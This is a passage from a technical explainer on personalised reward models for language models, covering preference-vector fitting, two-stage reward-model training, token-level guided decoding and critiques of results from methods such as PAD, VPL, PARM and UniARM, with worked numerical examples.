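The second term penalizes long vectors. (Shenfeld and colleagues print a plus sign in front of it, but maximizing that version would favour endlessly long vectors.) At the maximum the slope is zero, so with α = 1

$$w=\sum_i (1-p_i)\,d_i,\qquad p_i=\sigma(w\cdot d_i)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the fitted vector gives to the choice the engineer actually made. Each comparison pulls *w* in its own direction, and it pulls harder the less well *w* explains it.

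| Comparison | Difference in detail | Difference in humour | 1 − *p* after three | 1 − *p* after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | 0.124 | 0.164 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | | 0.376 |

After three comparisons, the weight on detail is 0.239 + 2 × 0.124 + 0.311 = 0.80, and the weight on humour is 0.239 + 0.124 = 0.36. As a check, these weights give *w* · *d* = 1.16 for the first comparison, so *p* = 0.761 and the shortfall is 0.239, matching the 0.239 in both sums. The engineer apparently likes detail and, to a lesser degree, jokes.

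The fourth pair has two equally technical answers, one of them much funnier. The fitted vector predicts a 67% chance that the engineer will pick the funnier one, but the engineer picks the serious one. Refitting to all four choices gives weights of 0.334 + 2 × 0.164 + 0.280 = 0.94 for detail and 0.334 + 0.164 − 2 × 0.376 = −0.25 for humour. The humour weight was positive before this choice because the first two answers that the engineer chose for their detail also happened to be funnier.

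The penalty stabilises the fit by limiting the size of *w*. The first three choices all agree with *w* = (1, 0), but *w* = (10, 0) fits them even better, so without a penalty the vector would grow forever. In PAD's decoding rule, doubling *w* has the same effect as doubling the guidance weight λ. The penalty therefore also affects how strongly the system steers, and a user with more consistent choices gets stronger steering.

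In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with VPL, whose rewards came out on very different scales for different users. They replaced the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1.

### Choosing the next question

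Since some questions reveal much more than others, PReF chooses them. It looks for the direction in which the choices so far have settled *w* the least, which is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}+\alpha I$$

After the engineer's first three choices, this direction is (−0.47, 0.88), so the most useful next pair would compare a funnier, somewhat less technical answer with a more serious, more technical one. The fourth comparison is close to this pair. PReF then generates two responses that differ along this direction and asks the user to pick one.

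Shenfeld and colleagues needed 10 to 20 such questions per user. When language models simulated the users, five answers were enough to beat a global reward model. With real people, PReF's responses won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default answers. That is a good result for so few questions, but the default answers are a weak baseline because GPT-4o had no information about the user.

Poddar and colleagues also let VPL choose its questions, which halved the number it needed. They showed this in simulated control tasks, such as steering an agent through a maze, but not with text.

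Two methods from 2025 collect the answers during normal use. T-POP learns a reward from choices the user makes while the system is generating text. UserAlign uses a few comparisons to find the user's favourite in a fixed pool of finished responses. It assumes every choice is error-free, which reduces the number of questions but makes a careless click more harmful. Both methods suit users who have no history and are willing to answer questions, but not those who just want the first reply.

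### When the reward model ignores the vector

VPL's encoder takes a few comparisons from a new user and outputs a probability distribution over *z*, without fitting anything for that user. The reward network then takes a sample of *z* along with the response. Training combines the pairwise loss with a penalty for moving the distribution away from a fixed one shared by all users.

If the encoder outputs the same distribution for every user, the penalty drops to zero, and the reward network can still predict many choices from the text alone. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this effect, known as posterior collapse, happens in practice. It turns VPL back into a global reward model.

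Three groups have tested VPL on simulated users built from the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Each type of user cares about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the reward-model accuracy of VPL, followed by that of a global reward model:

| Tested by | Reward model built on | Two user types | Four user types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 74.8%, 49.8% | 61.5%, 53.5% |
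| Kim and Kim | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7%, 62.6% | 57.1%, 57.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.2%, 49.9% | 58.6%, 58.5% |

The last row comes from *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Only VPL's own developers found that it helped. The choice of test pairs explains part of the difference. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the user types agree, so a global reward model scores only about 50% with two types. Kim and Kim's global model scored 63%, so their test evidently included many pairs with the same right answer for both types. The choice of pairs can't explain Wang and colleagues' result, because their global model also scored 50% and VPL did no better. They gave VPL four comparisons per user, within the range of two to eight that Poddar and colleagues describe.

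Kim and Kim test for collapse by reversing all of a user's choices and running the encoder again. A working encoder should output roughly the opposite vector, while a collapsed one returns the same vector. Their method, SPL, trains the encoder on these reversed users and penalizes it unless the vector changes sign. With four user types, SPL reached about 62%, against 57% for VPL. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, SPL was at most about three points ahead of the global model, and usually less than one.

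Even when a user vector avoids collapse and differs from user to user, it may not help predict what they will choose. In some of Kim and Kim's runs with two user types, around 90% of the entries in VPL's vector varied between users, yet VPL's accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the global model's.

### New users with little data

The "new users" in these tests are rarely very different from the users seen in training. The UltraFeedback users come in two or four types, and the same types appear in training and testing. The encoder therefore only has to recognise which known type a user belongs to, and in principle two well-chosen yes-or-no questions can tell four types apart. Real people don't fall into four types, and in PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between chatbot answers, users have an average of only 5.7 conversations, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization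 via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026).

Lee and colleagues object that PReF and LoRe estimate each user's weights in isolation and then treat the estimate as certain. The engineer's weight of 0.36 on humour, for example, had no measure of uncertainty attached. Their method, VRF, represents a user by a bell curve with a mean and a variance for each entry. It compares this curve with a set of shared curves, one per base reward, and gives more weight to the base rewards whose curves are closest. This lets VRF use patterns from the whole population when a user has made few comparisons. Lee and colleagues report that VRF beat VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on three datasets, for both seen and unseen users.

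Its measure of uncertainty has an odd property, though. VRF turns each comparison into its own bell curve, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and combines them as follows:

$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

The combined variance doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree. If one comparison points to +1 and another to −1, both with variance 1, the combined estimate has mean 0 and variance 0.5, so it becomes more certain even though the comparisons conflict. Lee and colleagues motivate their method with a user whose choices spread over several styles, and say that such a user should get a more uncertain estimate. The formula gives that result only if the encoder assigns large variances to the individual comparisons.

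Wang and colleagues take another route, which they call P-TTT. It briefly trains part of the reward model on the user's comparisons just before scoring. For every comparison, it adds a small correction to the weights in some of the layers:

$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^{+}-k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ are the layer's activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, *v* is a direction linked to higher reward, and η is the step size.

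In the one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the corrections change the reward of a new response by an amount proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i (k_i^{+}-k_i^{-})\Big)\cdot k_{\text{new}}$$

This is again *w* · φ, where *w* is the plain sum of the differences. For the engineer, the sum is (4, 2) after three comparisons and (4, 0) after four. The surprising fourth choice reduces the weight on humour to zero instead of reversing it, because the sum does not give more influence to comparisons that the vector explains badly.

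With four comparisons per user, P-TTT scored 74% to 75% with two user types and 64% to 65% with four. It scored 61% to 63% on PersonalLLM, where half of the test samples came from 20 simulated users who were absent from training, while a global reward model scored 49% to 50%. P-TTT's results are the best in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but all the users are simulated and the reward models have only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

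### Reading a history or a profile

A system can also derive the vector from text it already has, such as past conversations or a profile, so the user doesn't have to provide anything new. Poddar and colleagues mention earlier work that turns information about a user into an embedding, a list of numbers, and feeds it to the reward model. A related method, PLUS, writes a short summary of the user's preferences instead of computing an embedding. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PLUS scored 51% to 59%, at most two points above the global model.

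A reward model given a user's history may not infer the user's preferences from it. Wang and colleagues gave reward models a user's past comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the history implied the opposite preference. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same, when they should have changed. With P-TTT, 78% changed.

The models did use the history in some way. On the data with two user types, adding it raised one model's accuracy on the training pairs from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on test pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect shortcuts, such as recognising which questions appear in the history. Explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the labels made little difference with two user types and made results worse with four. A history is convenient when the user won't answer questions, but any system that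 uses one ought to pass the label-swap test first, which is easy to run.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

Every method so far gives a user one vector, whatever the question. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) argue in *EXACT* that this is often wrong. One of their users preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe and prose for advice on cramming. If someone wants technical answers at work and the opposite at home, and asks equally often in both places, the vectors for those two preferences average to zero.

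*EXACT* starts from 42 named attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "humor". For each past comparison, it looks for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most favour the chosen response over the rejected one. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and reuses that prompt's attributes. *EXACT* is a form of prompting, with no reward model or vector, but the same lookup would work with a separate *w* for each topic.

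PRISM has about 20 comparisons per user. *EXACT* learned from four fifths of them and correctly predicted 66% to 67% of the remaining choices. Drift, which gives each user a single set of weights over similar attributes and steers with a small language model, predicted 56% to 61% correctly. A separate reward model fine-tuned for each user predicted 50% to 59%. On a second dataset, of choices between summaries, looking up attributes by prompt beat using one fixed set per user by 6.5 to 8.8 points.

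Those numbers may be unreliable. Each run on PRISM used 10 users, which leaves around 40 test comparisons. With so few comparisons, chance alone should make the accuracy vary by about 7 points between sets of users, yet Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 1 point for *EXACT* and Drift over three sets. They also seem to have mislabeled the datasets in their examples, listing summaries of Reddit posts under PRISM. It is still plausible that preferences depend on the prompt, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

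Splitting by topic also makes the shortage of data worse. Twenty comparisons spread over five topics leave four for each, and the engineer's example shows that four comparisons reveal little about a user's preferences.

### Preferences outside the learned space

More comparisons don't help if the features don't measure what the user cares about. Suppose the engineer wants metric units, and the only features are detail and humour. Two answers that differ only in their units have *d* = (0, 0), so every *w* gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the metric answers are also more detailed, fitting *w* increases the weight on detail, and the system steers towards more detailed specifications even if they use feet and inches.

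A weighted sum of features can't express some preferences, even when it includes all the relevant features. For example, "Jokes are fine in short answers but not in long ones" depends on a combination of humour and length. VPL's network could in principle represent such a rule if its vector carried the information. With PReF or LoRe, one of the base rewards would have to capture the combination.

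The system can hold back a few of the user's comparisons and check whether the fitted vector predicts them better than a global reward model does. If it doesn't, even after fitting on more comparisons, the preference probably lies outside the space. The system can then use the global reward model instead, or state the preference in the prompt.

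## Training the reward model in two stages

Training determines which features the reward model has, and so which preferences any vector can express. PAD trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to score text while every user has the same vector. In the second, the model stays fixed and PAD trains only the layer that produces *w*.

### The data

Chen and colleagues trained on about 225,000 preference pairs from three sources:

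| Source | Pairs | Preferences covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 160,000 | Helpful, harmless, humorous, and combinations of these |
| HelpSteer2 | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Harmless |

The labels from the largest source came from reward models rather than people. Chen and colleagues used these models to score the conversations in a public dataset, following the recipe of Rewards-in-Context, another method for adapting a model to several preferences. They kept only the pairs whose scores on the relevant preference differed by 0.5 to 1.5. If these scores were Bradley–Terry rewards, the higher-scoring answer in such a pair would win between 62% and 82% of comparisons.

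Dropping the near-ties makes sense because their labels are mostly noise. The upper limit is odder because it removes the pairs with the clearest labels, and the paper gives no reason for it. HelpSteer2 has no such filter, so the answer with the higher rating in the dataset becomes the chosen one.

So a few reward models determined the labels for about 70% of the training pairs. Chen and colleagues again used reward models from Rewards-in-Context to evaluate PAD, so the same models may have supplied both the training labels and the test scores.

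Each training prompt states the preference in words before the question, so the same two answers can appear twice with opposite labels. For example, a joke might be labelled the better answer when the prompt asks for humour and the worse one when it asks for harmlessness.

### The procedure and the loss

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take Llama 3 8B as the backbone, the language model inside the reward model. Keep an untouched copy of it as the reference model, and add a head that turns the text of a preference into *w*.
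2. In stage one, freeze the head, set *w* to ones, and train the backbone on all the pairs.
3. In stage two, freeze the backbone and train the head on the same pairs.

Both stages minimize the same pairwise loss. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,w\cdot\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\hat{\pi}_{\theta}(y^+_t\mid s^+_t)}{\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+_t\mid s^+_t)}-\sum_t\log\frac{\hat{\pi}_{\theta}(y^-_t\mid s^-_t)}{\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-_t\mid s^-_t)}\Big]\Big)$$

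where $s_t$ is the text before token *t*. Each sum runs over all the tokens of one response.

Suppose there is only one feature, β = 1, and the log-ratios add up to 1.2 for the answer the engineer chose and −0.3 for the one they rejected. The trained model then makes the chosen answer 3.3 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected answer 0.74 times as likely. With *w* = 1, the number inside σ is 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5. Since σ(1.5) = 0.82, the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20.

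For a user with *w* = −1 who made the same choice, the number inside σ is −1.5, so the model gives that choice a probability of only 18% and the loss is 1.70.

Stage one reduces this loss by changing the log-ratios while *w* stays fixed, and stage two then fixes the log-ratios and changes only *w*. Raising *w* from −1 to 0 lowers the loss from 1.70 to 0.69, and raising it to 1 lowers the loss to 0.20.

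A loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the model scores both responses in the pair equally. Every pair starts at this loss in stage one because the trained model and the reference model are still identical, which makes all the log-ratios zero.

### Settings

Chen and colleagues trained an adapter instead of all 8 billion weights. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind, which adds the product of two thin matrices to an original weight matrix $W_0$:

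$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *B* is *m* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *n*, where the rank *r* is small. Chen and colleagues used rank 8 in all layers. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Training ran for three epochs (passes through the data) on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each GPU processed four pairs at a time and accumulated gradients over eight batches before each update, for a total of 128 pairs per update. Three passes over 225,000 pairs come to about 5,300 updates, a modest amount of training for a model of this size.

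In PAD's main text, *w* is a unit vector during stage one, but the pseudocode sets it to 1. A vector of 4,096 ones has length 64, and *w* multiplies β in the loss, so using that vector instead of a unit vector with equal entries makes the effective β 64 times larger. With the larger β, the loss gets close to zero while the log-ratios are still tiny, and these log-ratios are the token rewards that later have to steer the base model.

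### What freezing the backbone buys

All users share one set of features, so each new user needs only enough data to fit *w*. A separate reward model for each user needs far more. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) describes such models, each with about 4.6 million trainable parameters and trained on up to 3,000 examples per user for one group of tasks and up to 5,000 for another. The experiments covered only the 20 or 30 users with the most data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a separate model per user needed about 25 times as much data to match the performance of PReF, their shared-feature method.

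A new preference also can't damage the features. If the backbone doesn't change, an existing *w* keeps giving exactly the same token rewards, so an operator who adds a user doesn't have to retest everyone else. In PAD, though, one head produces the vectors for all preferences, so training it further on a new preference may shift the old vectors. Storing the old vectors avoids this problem.

Starting with matrix factorisation also makes training more stable, which is hard to achieve when the features and the vectors train together, as in PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten PReF models on the same data from different random starting points. Without the initial factorisation, performance varied much more from run to run, especially for new users.

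PAD's stage two avoids this difficulty. With fixed features, the number inside σ is linear in *w*, which is linear in the head's weights, so the loss is convex and has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

### What stage one can lose

Because what stage one learns is then frozen, stage two can't recover a distinction that stage one missed. Stage one, if implemented exactly as described, is likely to miss distinctions between users.

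Suppose the engineer and the cabin owner compare the same two answers and choose opposite ones, and the prompt doesn't say who is asking. Both have *w* = 1 in stage one. If Δ is the difference between the two answers' summed log-ratios, the total loss for the two choices is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest at Δ = 0. The backbone learns to score the two answers alike. In stage two, the engineer's vector and the cabin owner's vector both multiply zero, so no choice of *w* can separate them.

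When *w* is all ones, the loss depends only on the sum of the features, so training does not favor features that differ. With thousands of features, individual features could still differ while their sum is zero.

PAD avoids this problem by stating the preference in the prompt. The backbone can then learn Δ = 2 when the preference is "expert" and Δ = −2 when it is "plain". Opposite labels no longer cancel, because they belong to different prompts.

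But then stage one isn't preference-agnostic. The backbone's scores already adjust to the preference stated in the prompt, so *w* = 1 is right for both users and stage two has little left to improve. Stage one by itself is direct preference optimization on prompts that state a preference. In practice, the prompt may account for most of the personalisation that the theory attributes to the vector.

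The three datasets also give the head only about a dozen distinct preferences to learn from, while a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Many different settings of those weights would fit the dozen preferences equally well but give different results for a thirteenth. How PAD treats a new preference therefore depends a lot on how close its wording is, in the backbone's internal representation, to wording from training.

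### Evidence on features learned without users

The closest test of a preference-agnostic first stage is in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025). The researchers simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. They then tested whether their reward models, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, could predict the choices of 500 users absent from training, given ten comparisons from each.

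One model learned its features without any information about who had made each choice, then fitted only its last layer to the new user. It did no better than a global reward model that didn't adapt at all. Another learned 32 features together with a vector for each training user, and it predicted about 70% of the new users' choices correctly. The main difference between the two is that only the second learned its features from training that distinguished between users, and this seems to explain why it did better.

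The result doesn't apply directly to PAD, because these users had no written preference in the prompt, but it does suggest what would happen to PAD without that text. The advantage was also less consistent when Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models to simulate more realistic users. In that test, the model with user-specific training usually matched or beat the alternatives.

They also work out how many users the training data should include. For a fixed reward model and a large number *m* of raters who each label *n* pairs, their bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on the whole population is approximately

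$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\Big)}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the loss among one rater's pairs, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss among raters, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Collecting more pairs per rater shrinks only the first term. If the two variances are equal and the budget is 10,000 labels, 10,000 raters with one label each give a bound one-seventh as large as 100 raters with 100 labels each.

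By this reasoning, PAD's data contain many pairs but cover too few preferences, only about a dozen. More pairs of the same kind would do little for a user who wants something else.

Chen and colleagues report no ablation of the two stages, meaning no experiment that removes or changes one of them to see what it contributes. Three runs on the same test pairs would go a long way:

- State the preference in the prompt, but keep *w* at ones. This measures what stage one does alone.
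- Remove the preference from the reward model's prompt, but keep the *w* that the head derived from it. This measures what the vector does alone.
- Use both, as PAD does.

If the first run scores as well as the third, stage two is unnecessary, and PAD is a reward model with a well-written prompt.

### Training on every mix of preferences at once

The main alternative is to let the reward model see different preference vectors from the start. *PARM* does this for a fixed set of *k* preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Its *w* holds the user's weights on these preferences, which sum to one. The reward is a sum of log-probabilities, as in GenARM. Every training step goes as follows:

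1. Draw a random *w*, for example 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness.
2. Compute the adapter that belongs to this *w*.
3. For each preference, take a batch of pairs with labels for that preference and compute the pairwise loss.
4. Multiply each loss by its weight in *w*, add them up, and update the adapter.

GenARM trains its reward models separately, so none of them has any information about the others. PARM trains on the mixtures themselves.

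The difficulty is that *w* may have only two or three entries, while the reward model has billions of weights. PARM's solution is a bilinear adapter, which puts a small matrix between the two thin matrices of LoRA. The adapter has a shared part and a part that depends on the preferences:

$$W = W_0 + B_1M_1A_1 + B_2M_2(w)A_2$$

This leaves out a constant scaling factor. $M_1$ is the same for every user, while a linear layer computes $M_2$ from *w*. Both were 4-by-4 matrices in the experiments. For two preferences and a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, this adds 48 parameters to the 65,536 in an ordinary rank-8 adapter.

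*PARM* justifies this form with a theorem. An ordinary adapter *BA* is a sum of *r* matrices, each made from one column of *B* and the matching row of *A*. Putting a matrix *M* between them lets every column combine with every row, which gives *r*² building blocks instead of *r*. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't make a single adapter more powerful, because ordinary LoRA can learn the product *BM* in place of *B* and get the same result. The gain comes when *B* and *A* stay fixed and only *M* changes from user to user. Even then, $M_2$ depends linearly on *w*, so with two preferences it can only move along a straight line between two learned matrices.

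### How well joint training works

*PARM*'s main test used questions that invite harmful answers, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *PARM* trained its reward model on 8,000 examples and used it to steer Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Two existing reward models scored the answers for 11 mixes of the two preferences, from harmlessness only to helpfulness only.

Each mix gives one point, its average helpfulness and average harmlessness. Each point and a fixed reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. If the reference point is (0, 0), the points (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a hypervolume of 5. Adding (2, 2) raises it to 6, because the new point offers a compromise that the other two didn't cover.

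Hypervolume doesn't depend on which user gets which answer, so swapping the outputs for "all helpfulness" and "all harmlessness" would leave it unchanged. The same swap would lower the second metric, mean inner product, which is the sum of each score times the user's weight for it, averaged over the preference mixes. If the two outputs score (3, 1) and (1, 3) on helpfulness and harmlessness, the mean inner product for these two users is 3 when each gets the right output and 1 when the outputs are swapped.

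Xie and colleagues reran GenARM and PARM in February 2026 alongside their own model, UniARM, so there are two sets of results on this task:

| Reward model | Hypervolume, *PARM* | Hypervolume, Xie and colleagues | Mean inner product, *PARM* | Mean inner product, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 99.3 | 97.7 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 109.0 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| PARM without the shared part | 104.4 | – | 2.38 | – |
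| UniARM | – | 129.2 | – | 3.58 |
| UniARM without the global loss | – | 123.5 | – | 3.23 |
| UniARM without the shared part or the global loss | – | 99.5 | – | 2.20 |

PARM beats GenARM by 14 points of hypervolume, but loses 9 of those points when the whole adapter depends on the preferences. This suggests that much of what the reward model needs to learn is common to all preferences, which is also the idea behind PAD's stage one. Unlike PAD, PARM learns the common and personal parts together.

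The exact sizes of these gaps are less certain. PARM's hypervolume fell by 4 points in the rerun, and GenARM's mean inner product more than doubled. Shorter answers may explain some of these changes, since Xie and colleagues stopped generation at 512 tokens and *PARM* at 1,024. *PARM* also trained its model for two epochs and GenARM's for one. However, the three methods rank in the same order on both metrics and in other tests. When the same 7-billion-parameter reward models steered a 65-billion-parameter base model, PARM led GenARM by 7 points and UniARM led PARM by 11, about half the lead each had with the smaller base model.

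### What UniARM changes

Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's two parts don't separate cleanly. The shared part can pick up features that belong to one preference, and the preference-dependent part can miss some of its own. UniARM therefore extracts features only once, for everybody, and lets the preferences adjust them:

$$\tilde{h} = (1 + a)\odot h' + b$$

Here *h′* is a list of shared features inside the reward model, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The lists *a* and *b* depend on the user. To compute them, UniARM turns a sentence about each preference ("The response should be cheerful and amusing") into an embedding and mixes the embeddings according to *w*. A user who wants more humour gets larger values of the features that go with humour. Like PAD, UniARM reweights shared features, but it does so inside the network, layer by layer, and trains the features together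 with the part that computes *a* and *b*.

The other change is a global loss. PARM's loss is computed for each preference separately and doesn't account for how large the differences between the answers' scores are. Suppose answer 1 scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, answer 2 scores 1 and 3, and the user's weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Answer 1 is more helpful, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, so PARM's loss is smallest when the reward model gives answer 1 a 70% chance of being the better one. But the weighted totals are 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 for answer 1 and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 for answer 2, so this user should get answer 2.

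UniARM adds a second pairwise loss, with a weight of 0.5 on this task, that uses the weighted total as its label. In the example, the chance for answer 1 falls from 70% to 47%, just enough to reverse the choice.

The global loss improved hypervolume by about 6 points, and the shared part accounts for another 24. The smaller gain deserves some caution because the numerical scores needed for the weighted totals come from reward models, apparently the same ones that later scored the test answers. Even without the global loss, UniARM beats PARM by almost 15 points.

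Neither *PARM* nor Xie and colleagues include PAD in their results, so nobody has directly compared two-stage training with joint training. The two approaches also suit different situations. PARM and UniARM need labels for every preference before training and work best when the list of preferences is short and settled. PAD accepts any preference a user can put into words, though it is unclear how well its head handles unfamiliar ones.

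### Signs of bad training

A falling loss says little about whether the reward model has learned to tell users apart. More specific signs are easy to check:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays near 0.69 on pairs where users disagree | Opposite choices cancel | State the preference in the prompt, or train a vector for each rater from the start |
| Swapping two users' vectors hardly changes the scores | The prompt does the personalising, or the head gives everyone the same vector | Leave the preference out of some training prompts; if that doesn't help, drop the vector |
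| Results vary widely between random seeds | Features and vectors were unstable when trained together | Start from a matrix factorisation and penalise long vectors |
| The log-ratios of chosen responses add up to less than zero | The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses | Lower the learning rate or stop earlier |
| The model does well on new prompts but badly on new users | Too many features or too few raters | Use fewer features; collect labels from more people |
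| Scores jump or bunch together as the weights change | Preferences interfere with each other | Share the features, train on random mixes, add a global loss |

Negative log-ratios are easy to miss because the loss looks normal. Sums of −2.0 for the chosen response and −3.5 for the rejected one give the same loss, 0.20, as sums of 1.2 and −0.3. But in the first case, training has made both responses less likely and shifted the lost probability to text that appears in neither. During decoding, the reward model may then push the base model towards wording that no labeller has judged. Plotting the two sums separately makes the problem visible.

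Shenfeld and colleagues found that with 40 comparisons per user, using more than six features brought little improvement. The singular values of the table of users and choices also levelled off at roughly six, so developers can use that table to estimate the number of features before any training. Barreto and colleagues needed 32 or more features for their invented users with 13 likes and dislikes. They warn that with too many features, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each training user, which is useless for anyone new.

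Xie and colleagues give an example of erratic scores. They asked the steered model how to vandalise a classroom and lowered the weight on helpfulness in steps of 0.1. With PARM, the helpfulness score was 3.8 at a weight of 0.6, rose to 11.1 at 0.5, and fell to −3.6 at 0.4. At 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, PARM produced the same refusal word for word. UniARM's score declined more evenly, from 14.4 at a weight of 1.0 to −1.8 at 0.3, but then rose to 1.6 at 0.2. Scores on a single prompt can vary like this by chance, so the check needs averages over many prompts. If average helpfulness still rises when the user lowers its weight, the weight doesn't control helpfulness in the way the user would expect.

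## Combining the two models' scores at each token

With a trained reward model and a preference vector, a program can start writing for a particular user. PAD's decoding loop does this one token at a time:

1. Set the text so far, *s*, to the prompt.
2. Run the base model on *s* to get the probability of every token in its vocabulary.
3. Keep the *k* most likely tokens and drop the rest.
4. Compute *w* from the stated preference. Run the reward model and its untrained copy on *s*, and give each remaining candidate its token reward, *w* times the log-ratio.
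5. Multiply each token reward by λ, add it to the candidate's base log-probability, and pick the candidate with the highest total.
6. Add that token to *s* and return to step 2.

Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 and *k* to 10. Their pseudocode computes *w* again for every token, but the preference doesn't change during a response, so a program can compute *w* once and store it. The pseudocode also runs for a fixed number of steps, but in practice the loop should stop when it picks the end marker, a special token that closes a response. The reward model scores that marker like any other candidate, so it influences the length of an answer as well as its wording.

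### Three users and four words

Suppose the text so far is "The difference between the two groups was", and the base model's four most likely next tokens are listed below. The reward model has two separate features, expert and plain, as PAD's theory requires.

| Candidate | Base probability | Log-probability | Expert | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "significant" | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "clear" | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
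| "statistically" | 0.15 | −1.90 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| "fun" | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

With λ = 1, the totals for three users are:

| Candidate | *w* = (1, 0) | *w* = (0, 1) | *w* = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "significant" | −0.69 − 0.20 = −0.89 | −0.69 − 0.40 = −1.09 | −0.69 − 0.30 = −0.99 |
| "clear" | −1.20 − 0.50 = −1.70 | −1.20 + 0.60 = −0.60 | −1.20 + 0.05 = −1.15 |
| "statistically" | −1.90 + 1.40 = −0.50 | −1.90 − 0.90 = −2.80 | −1.90 + 0.25 = −1.65 |
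| "fun" | −3.00 − 1.00 = −4.00 | −3.00 + 0.20 = −2.80 | −3.00 − 0.40 = −3.40 |

The user who wants expert text gets "statistically", and the one who wants plain text gets "clear". The user with equal weights gets "significant", even though its reward is negative, because mixing the two preferences nearly cancels the rewards of the other words. The base model would have picked the same word, so this user gets no personalisation at this token.

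On the next pass, the expert user's text ends in "was statistically". The base model gives almost all its probability to "significant", so the reward has little effect on which token is chosen. Steering mostly changes the output at the minority of tokens where several continuations are plausible.

### The size of λ

For the expert user, "statistically" has a log-probability 1.20 lower than "significant" but a reward 1.60 higher. Its combined score is higher only if 1.60λ is greater than 1.20, so the choice returns to "significant" once λ falls below about 0.75.

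The user with equal weights gets three different words as λ grows. "Significant" wins up to a λ of 1.46, then "clear" wins up to 3.47, and after that "statistically" wins because it has the highest reward, 0.25. Raising λ makes the base model's probabilities count for less, until the choice between candidates depends only on the reward.

The same λ can steer one system gently and another harshly, because the size of the token rewards depends on training. When Xu and colleagues trained one of their GenARM reward models, they multiplied the log-probabilities by 0.05 in the pairwise loss. The summed log-probabilities of the two responses then have to differ by 40, rather than 2, to give a labeller's choice a probability of 88%. Xu and colleagues still decoded with λ = 1, as Chen and colleagues did with a very different reward model.

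Different preferences may need different weights as well. When Xu and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they kept the weight on helpfulness plus a fifth of the weight on harmlessness equal to 1. The weight on harmlessness could therefore be as high as 5, while the weight on helpfulness never went above 1.

Chen and colleagues chose λ = 1 and *k* = 10 because these values gave the highest average reward on their validation data. Raising λ increased the reward scores at first, but past a certain point the helpfulness and harmlessness scores began to fall. They suggest that heavy steering takes the text too far from the base model's knowledge. They mention no such fall for humour, so a λ that suits a user who wants humour may be too large for one who wants helpful answers.

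The vocabulary also became slightly more varied as λ grew. The diversity score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct. It detects repetition, but gibberish can score well because random words rarely repeat.

### Which candidates get a reward

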